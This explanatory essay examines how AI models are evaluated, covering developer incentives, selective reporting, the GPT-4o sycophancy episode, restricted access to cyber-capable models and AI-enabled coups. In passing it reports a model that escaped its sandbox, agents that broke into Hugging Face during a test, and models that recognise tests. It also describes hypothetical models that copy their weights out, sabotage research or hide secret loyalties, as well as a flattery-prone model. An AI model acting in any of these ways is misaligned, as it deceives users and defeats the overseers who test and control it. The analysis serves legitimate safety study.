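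Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining precisely what the test should measure. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas of what one was, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts. The resulting scores are precise, but it is unclear exactly what they measure. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of stereotyping whose word pairs included "Norwegian" and "salmon".

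Other choices are hidden in the same way. To measure how much of its training data a model repeats, researchers have to decide whether a match requires 30 tokens in a row or 50, and whether a translation counts. Each decision changes the score, which matters in disputes over copyright and privacy. If the researchers don't write down a definition, people outside the field can only find these decisions by studying the test itself, which most of them are not equipped to do.

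The setting of use matters at every level of an evaluation, including how its terms are defined. Evaluators who define false medical advice have to decide whether it includes advice that is right for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, or a true answer that leaves out an urgent warning. The right choice for a tool used by doctors may be wrong for a public chatbot. Wallach and colleagues therefore want researchers to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

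Wallach and colleagues' argument has less force when the thing being measured is easy to observe. Evaluators can see that a model has taken over a test computer without a theory of hacking. But they need definitions to judge whether that model meets a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to "many" critical systems that are "well-protected". Wallach and colleagues admit that getting the field to adopt their framework would take a lot of work, and they do not claim that better measurements will inevitably lead to better decisions.

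### Use inside the company

People usually first use a new model inside the company that built it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests timed to a public release come too late for some of the most serious risks. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which can harm the public while still in the laboratory. Testing before sale makes sense for products such as cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer.

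METR describes three ways this could happen with AI. Someone could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, perhaps for ideological reasons, without anyone outside the company knowing how powerful it was. Or the model could pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. A company can end the risks of internal use by switching the model off, but it has to protect the weights from theft for as long as they exist.

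This treats internal use as a form of deployment. Tests of the finished product may represent internal use badly, because staff may work with versions that lack the public safeguards and may connect them to the company's own code and computers. Tests of the bare model are therefore more informative about internal use than about the public product, which gives supporters of model testing and their critics some common ground. METR asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it. It also recommends better security for the weights, monitoring of internal use, more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

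OpenAI has since adopted part of this idea by checking Astra before wide internal use. The Hugging Face break-in also supports METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders with no customer involved. But the agents broke in during a test, so testing earlier would not have been enough without better containment. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, because it can prevent criminals from misusing a public model and knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely.

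### Measurability and responsibility

If safety depends on the setting, the safety of a general-purpose model may be hard to measure, because it has countless settings. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: measures must apply to performance in the real world, researchers must keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and norms for evaluation. Medicine regulators, for example, approve a drug for a particular condition and dose rather than as safe in general, and they continue to collect reports of side effects.

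The comparison is limited because a drug usually has a few approved uses and a chatbot has no such list. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators begin with hypothetical uses, especially high-risk ones, map the steps a person would take in each, and then monitor actual use after release. The acceptable error rate could differ between uses, since a false statement matters more in a news service than in a tool for writing fiction. Evaluators have practical ways to test some of these settings, but Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation will always miss some harms, particularly small effects spread over many people. The objection is therefore right that no test can certify a general-purpose model as safe everywhere. A developer can still measure how safe the model is for a stated use and say which uses have not been tested.

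Another worry is that developers will blame the setting whenever something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies would find it more convenient to treat safety as a property of the model, because a developer would then be liable when its guarantees failed and could otherwise disclaim responsibility. They argue that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so should morally bear some of the costs of the bad ones. They know of no legal tool that would enforce this, but as a first step they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They link this to the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply.

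Weidinger and colleagues instead give the main responsibility for testing capabilities to the model's developer, for human interaction to the company that builds the application, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside groups. This division could let each party assume that another has dealt with a problem. But the biggest developers also run the most popular applications, so they would be responsible for testing both capabilities and human interaction. They also hold the records of how people use their products, which outsiders would need to study systemic impact. It is harder to hold a developer of open-weight models responsible for the setting of use, because it cannot see how people use downloaded copies, though it knows before releasing the weights that this will be the case.

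## The case that developers' incentives shape what is tested and reported

The companies that hold the records of how people use AI systems also sell those systems. A worrying test result can delay a release or put off customers, while a good one helps sell the product. Critics conclude that a developer's own tests will tend to give reassuring results even if everyone involved is honest. Staff can favour the company without falsifying anything when they decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model, how long to keep looking, which results to publish and what to train the model on.

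*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". It argues that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. This is a claim about motives, and a motive alone does not prove any result wrong. Much of the available evidence shows only that a developer had the opportunity to tilt a result unnoticed. To show bias, critics need a case in which a result or decision moved in the developer's favour, or staff who admit that they left something out for commercial reasons.

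### Choice of tests and effort

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias against social groups was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Others gave non-commercial reasons for not running evaluations. They lacked staff, or good tests did not exist and would take a very long time to design. The first interviewee's account is direct evidence that business interests affect the choice of tests, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns social harms, not weapons or hacking.

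Outsiders have a harder time judging how much effort a developer put into a test. As GPT-4 Turbo's hacking results showed, a model can score far higher with better tools, so a developer can get a low score by not trying very hard. A company that wants a high score in coding has good reason to keep improving its prompts and tools, but it has less reason to do so on a weapons test, where a low score is convenient.

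*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for the commitment in its safety framework to match the efforts of likely attackers when testing its models. The developer lists suitable methods, such as training the model further on the dangerous skill and connecting it to the tools that help it most. But it does not explain what resources it expects attackers to have, and it could say more about how much computing power it will use for the extra training. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has tried hard enough. They could look for bias by comparing how much a company spends on getting the best results from a model on a coding benchmark and on a weapons test.

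Weak effort and missing detail can also have innocent explanations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating frontier systems' capabilities "nascent" and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after release. It also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. OpenAI's testing of Astra is evidence against the suspicion that developers avoid worrying results, since the company built a second, harder exploit test that helped to confirm the worrying result of the first. The critics have shown that developers have the opportunity to test with too little effort, but not that their incentives lead them to do so.

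### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and now sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough testing. All three articles relay the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. When a journalist asked OpenAI about it, a spokesperson referred to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

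Testers have remained short of time since then, as SecureBio was with Astra. Less time makes a clean result more likely, whatever the model is like. If testers found serious flaws at random, once every 20 working days on average (an invented rate), the chance of finding none in *t* days would be e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>. That is 82% for the four days that SecureBio had, 37% for the 20 days in the AEF-1 standard and about 0.2% for six months. Automated attacks let today's testers do more in a day than testers could in 2023, and a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But if a company shortens testing to keep up with its competitors, testers are likely to miss more flaws, so the error will usually be in the company's favour.

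The Financial Times report is evidence that competition can change testing conditions. It does not identify a model that OpenAI would have held back if testers had had more time. OpenAI has also accepted delays, as it did after the Hugging Face incident.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Critics can show the effect of selective reporting most precisely in a capability ranking, Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports rankings. If models A and B have skills *β*<sub>A</sub> and *β*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). The scores are reliable only if the votes are a fair sample.

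*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories had none. The Arena had not announced this practice, and Singh and colleagues think only certain providers knew about it.

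Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions in the Arena. Each version's score is its true value plus random error, because only a limited number of people vote on it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5*s* above the true value, compared with about 0.6*s* for two versions and 2*s* for 27. The company can publish a genuine Arena score and still mislead readers, who do not know about the other nine.

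Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% intervals, *s* was about 11 points, and a company that entered ten identical copies could expect its best score to be about 17 points too high.

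They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Here the higher-scoring version may really have been better, at least at pleasing Arena voters. Companies routinely build several versions of a product and choose one, which is fine, but publishing the same score they used to choose it introduces bias. A second round of voting on the chosen version alone would remove that bias.

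The size of the effect on actual rankings is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of other companies' private versions, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Still, they show that companies used the opportunity and that using it inflates scores.

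The study does not show that anyone has done this with a safety test, but a developer could run a refusal test on ten checkpoints and publish the best result, which would inflate the score in the same way. Anthropic normally reports results from final snapshots. This gives some protection, but it would not help if a company chose its final snapshot for its score on the same test. For the Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and publicly limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time for each provider.

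### What developers leave blank

For safety tests, the problem is more often that developers publish no comparable score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a table of results for seven well-known models on nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, such as fairness, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Most of the 63 entries are blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has one for StrongREJECT, a security benchmark. Almost all the leading developers publish results on general capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, but the index's two previous editions noted the same gap.

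A company may have tested for a problem even if its entry is blank. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely report the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Independent benchmarking sites such as Epoch's and Artificial Analysis also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, although they do not sell the models. Part of the reason is that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. This is a weaker excuse for developers' inconsistent reporting of resistance to jailbreaks, which matters in almost every use.

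The incentives of the people who make safety benchmarks give developers another reason to ignore their work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark makers, four in industry and one in academia, for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, because updating took a lot of time and money and they had little incentive to do it. One of these four had meant to improve his, but he never learned whether anyone was using it. The one who did update his benchmark gave each version an expected expiry date, because published questions soon end up in developers' training data.

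The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, user feedback and records of use, and adjusted these tests as new problems appeared. One of the five thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media cannot represent the whole field, but their accounts suggest that a developer may skip a public benchmark because it is out of date rather than because it expects a bad score. Outsiders then have to trust internal tests they can't see.

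Reuel and colleagues looked at social harms more systematically. They examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored these from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while those by outsiders averaged 2.64.

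This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on privacy was very likely to describe a privacy test in detail, whereas developers' reports had to cover all seven subjects to score well. Commercial interest also cannot explain the whole gap, because developers with less of it did little better. In reports published with a model, academic groups averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56 each, and government bodies 0.36.

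Changes at the same company over time are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell considerably after the third quarter of 2023. A lack of methods does not explain why companies would stop reporting figures they had reported before. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Average detail across the seven subjects recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025. Still, less disclosure together with a stated motive is good evidence of bias in reporting on these subjects. It does not show that developers hide results about weapons or cyberattacks, which the study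 left out.

Readers often cannot check the scores that developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test and developers supplied 0.0%. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different settings could explain these differences, which would point to bias only if the developers' scores were consistently more flattering.

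Technical reports on open-weight models have similar weaknesses. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 of them and found that 22 copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, which may have used different test conditions. Only eight reran every competing model under the same conditions, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. These practices make it easier for developers to present favourable comparisons, but the findings don't show how many have done so.

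### Training for approval

A company can also raise a model's score by training it for the test. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model with the same budget but different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely follows Arena rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The experiment shows how useful the data could be, but it doesn't show that either company trained on it.

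Training for approval did affect a product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail what went wrong.

During this kind of training, the model writes answers, the company's software scores them using several reward signals, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form, the total reward became *r* + *wu*, where *r* is the reward from the older signals, *u* is users' approval and *w* is the weight on that approval. If a flattering answer loses *a* points on the older signals but gains *b* points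 in approval, training favours it when *wb* is greater than *a*. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and most of the results looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. This trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, and users sometimes approve of flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception more to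 track progress. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related subjects, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

The people who tried the model by hand came closest to noticing the sycophancy. None reported it explicitly, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to put automated evaluations and user trials ahead of the human testers' judgement.

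By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

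This is strong evidence that a measure of popularity biased both the training and the decision to launch. The evidence that OpenAI put money ahead of safety is weaker. OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in its account, and a company could make the same mistake while sincerely trying to be helpful. But pleasing users in the short term also keeps them using a product, so a company under commercial pressure is especially likely to trust a measure of popularity.

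### When alarming results are useful

Anton Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, that developers can gain from alarming findings as well as reassuring ones. If a model can plan deceptively or break into computers, investors and customers may conclude that it is very capable. Developers can encourage this impression by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in a system card.

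Leicht sees a related problem among the evaluators, who want attention from the press and policymakers. A dangerous act that occurs in 1% of tests makes nearly as good a headline as one that occurs in 50%, so evaluators have less reason to measure carefully how often a model misbehaves under ordinary conditions. Some also share funders with organisations that campaign for compulsory evaluations, which makes it easy for opponents to accuse these evaluators of self-interest.

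Results of this kind often fail to settle arguments. If a model schemes after testers prompt it to pursue a goal regardless of the consequences, people who were already worried will say it can scheme, and sceptics will say it did as it was told. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. He also fears people will get used to ignoring evaluations. If a company releases a model after alarming results and nothing terrible happens, sceptics can cite the episode when the next warning comes. He would like each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from no release to release without limits, and a statement of whether the danger lies in the current model or in the direction of progress.

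Leicht offers an argument rather than a measurement, but it helps explain what a biased system card might look like. A developer benefits most if people believe its model is both extremely powerful and under control, so it would have reason to emphasise dangerous capabilities and play down bad behaviour. OpenAI's main findings about Astra, a Critical rating in cybersecurity and no failures in the honeypot test, fit that description, though this does not make either of them false. AISI's own tests support the capability finding. The honeypot result, however, came from OpenAI, and outside evidence that Astra often recognised tests is a reason to treat it with caution.

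### Reputation, liability and customers

Companies also have commercial reasons to find problems, because a harmful product can damage their reputation, lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues partly support this. Interviewees said that developers test intensively for sensitive content, such as hate speech, and worry that it could harm their reputation. Sensitive content was also the subject that developers and outsiders together reported on most consistently. One interviewee said that companies run evaluations to comply with regulation and to understand their risks before making a decision.

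These incentives work best for harms that people notice quickly and can trace to the company. The public benefits from a test if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost, but the company gains only if its own share of that harm is greater than the cost. If a test costs $10 million, including the cost of any delay, and prevents an expected $50 million of harm, the company gains only if it would bear more than a fifth of that harm. The share may be large when a chatbot produces hate speech under the company's name. It is probably much smaller when a model slightly worsens many people's judgement over several years, or when a criminal uses it without leaving a trace. Liability law could raise the share, but only if victims can prove where the harm came from.

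Customers in the trial of the GPT-4o update liked it, which encouraged OpenAI to launch it. Feedback from wider use then helped to expose the problem within days. The market corrected this mistake fairly quickly, but only after the release. That would be too late for a model that helped someone build a weapon.

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI explained the errors behind GPT-4o's sycophancy and amended Astra's system card to limit what readers should conclude from it. Anthropic disclosed how often Mythos 5 had reached outside its sandbox. These disclosures show that companies do not hide every unfavourable finding. They show less about how much companies leave out, because users had already seen the sycophancy, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 figure alongside a much better one for its successor.

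*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may disclose selectively, and suggests that requiring their model cards to be consistent with their usage policies and licences would make this harder. It also recommends third-party audits. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a test that a company ran and never mentioned. Readers can't tell what share of its bad results a company publishes unless they know how many tests it ran. A company could give them this information by publishing its list of planned tests before it has any results.

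## The case that evaluation should ask who gains power

A developer could publish its full list of planned tests and report every result honestly, and readers would still not learn who gains power from the model. Critics who want evaluations to cover this make three separate claims:

- Developers and governments decide what counts as a risk and how much of it is acceptable.
- Developers decide who receives a dangerous capability.
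- A system that works exactly as intended can still concentrate power in a few hands.

Companies and governments have already made many decisions about acceptable risk and access, so critics can point to what happened. But the claim about systems that work as intended is mostly a forecast about AI far more capable than today's.

### Deciding how safe is safe enough

In engineering, a risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations have taken the job of setting these thresholds away from democratic bodies. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. They write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, but they expect military standards to influence civilian ones.

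They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated estimating a risk, which is a technical task, from deciding how much of it to accept, which depends on what the public values. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he compared to the risks people normally accept in daily life. A regulator can compare a reactor's estimated risk with a limit like this and refuse a licence if the risk is too high.

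OpenAI's Critical threshold contains no such number. It describes what a model can do, but not how much risk is tolerable once a model can do it. OpenAI released Astra because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company both estimated the risk and decided what was sufficient, two jobs that Starr wanted different people to do.

Starr also distinguished individual risk (one person's yearly chance of death) from societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people). He observed that autocratic governments and armies put too much weight on societal risk, while democracies use both measures. Khlaaf and West believe that talk of an arms race with China and of "existential" risk has pushed American policy towards the societal measure. The choice of measure affects which tests seem important. For example, a military system that occasionally mistakes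 a civilian for a target does badly on individual risk but could pass every test designed to detect catastrophes.

The nuclear precedent is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and West suggest. Starr was trying to commercialise nuclear power when he developed his methods, so he too was a technologist proposing a limit in which he had a stake. The important difference is that public bodies could reject it. Khlaaf and West also group people who want to speed up military AI with people who worry about existential risk, many of whom want development to slow down. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, want regulators to halt high-risk development whenever a company cannot justify its assumptions.

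Governments make such choices too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the change would help the economy grow and protect citizens from people who would use AI against them. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the new centre to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign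 regulation of American technology.

Ministers decided on political grounds that a public testing institute should cover cyberattacks but not discrimination. No measurement could have shown that only cyberattacks deserved one. A government may reasonably give a small team a narrow job, especially one that needs rare expertise, but this choice affects which harms the public will have independent evidence about.

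### Choosing who gets the capability

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to organisations it chose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

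The safety case for giving defenders the model first is strong. Widely used software contains flaws that people have missed for decades. Mythos Preview found one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. If attackers and defenders received the model on the same day, attackers could exploit such flaws before anyone had repaired them. A head start gives the software's maintainers time to repair them first. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which left little time for repairs.

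Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. Each had to meet security requirements and maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible for protecting as many people as possible through a few partners, but it favours suppliers that are already large. A small country's power company could hardly meet it, even if an attack would black out the whole country. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities, and it had earlier suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

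Early access has commercial value too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from attackers. A security firm with access to the model may find flaws that its competitors miss and build products they cannot match. Nobody has yet measured how large this advantage is.

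OpenAI disclosed less about its choices. The public version of Astra will find and fix weaknesses in code, but it refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access to the advanced functions later through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue, but its announcement did not name the first "alpha testers" or explain how it had picked them. OpenAI did give evidence that supports caution. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's refusals alone would still have let some attackers through. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the programme, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

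Anthropic's process has become more open. Since 6 October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for one of three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each, which need evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports.
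- Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

The criteria are published, so a rejected applicant can see what was missing and apply again after seven days. But Anthropic writes the rules, judges the applications and can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation. It selected the Glasswing members before these rules existed, and they move into the top tier.

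The US government has also shown that it can overrule the company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced the public release of Fable 5, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak. It considered the jailbreak minor and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude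 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

Model tests showed that the capability was dangerous enough to restrict, but they could not determine whether a bank in New York should get access before a hospital in Nairobi, or whether a company or a government should decide. The restriction can be right on safety grounds and still give whoever administers it a great deal of influence.

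### Loyal soldiers and secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument much further in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The AI would not have to malfunction, because if developers learn to make AI reliably do what they want, they can also make it do what one person wants.

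Even dictators currently need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to process their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can check a dictator's power by refusing. Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken this check.

An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal to its leader. Suppose an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The army deploys them anyway because it is under pressure to keep up with a rival power. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

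AI systems could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a next generation of models that appear to serve everyone but are loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and a government might eventually buy a compromised system for its army. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

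Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. If their systems were far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and political strategy, these people could use them to take over existing military robots or plan a more traditional coup. Exclusive access would also help with the other two methods, for example by letting a company's leader hide a loyalty so well that outsiders couldn't find it.

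These possibilities call for different evaluations. Testers could check an army's robots by giving them an illegal order from a simulated head of state. Testing behaviour would do much less to uncover a secret loyalty, because the model would behave well until the right moment. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine training data and code as well as the model. No test of the model would reveal exclusive access, since the model's abilities are the same whoever controls it. Outsiders would need to know who can use which version, and with how much computing power.

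The argument depends on several uncertain steps. AI would have to surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought said in 2025 required capabilities far beyond those of the time. The loyalty scenarios also require governments and armies to rely on AI. A leader would have to attempt a coup, and the remaining checks would have to fail. Hacking is the skill on Forethought's list in which models have since improved most clearly, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest range showed. But a simulated network is very different from a state's armed forces, and Astra's results do not show that a model can plan a seizure of power.

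In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, who rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their ratings over three rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Power centralisation ranked fourth of 24 risks by expected severity over five years, at 3.47 out of 5. The top three all scored 3.49, so the order among these four means little. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

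On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an economic loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures do not estimate the chance of a coup. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief. The study is good evidence that the concern is mainstream among people who work on AI risk, but a weak guide to how likely any particular scenario is.

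### Asking models to help take power

Researchers have begun to test whether models will help people gain power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) contains 576 requests of three types. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else, for example by winning a promotion that displaces a superior. In the last two types, the loser may be one person, a group or a whole society. Each request describes a situation in about a hundred words, then asks for help without naming a method. Another 192 requests shift no power but touch on subjects that models often refuse, such as dark fiction.

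The researchers sent each request once to each of 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a refusal if it gave no substantive help toward the user's goal. On 60 answers that people also labelled, its judgment matched the majority human label 88% of the time.

On average, the 24 models refused 3.1% of self-empowerment requests, 14.5% of disempowerment requests and 23.6% of power grabs, and each model's refusal rates rose in that order. Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a society would, so the models still gave some help in most of the society cases. It is unclear how worrying this is, because none of the power-shifting requests involved harmful or illegal means. For example, someone who wants help unseating a minister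 at the next election is also trying to take power from another person.

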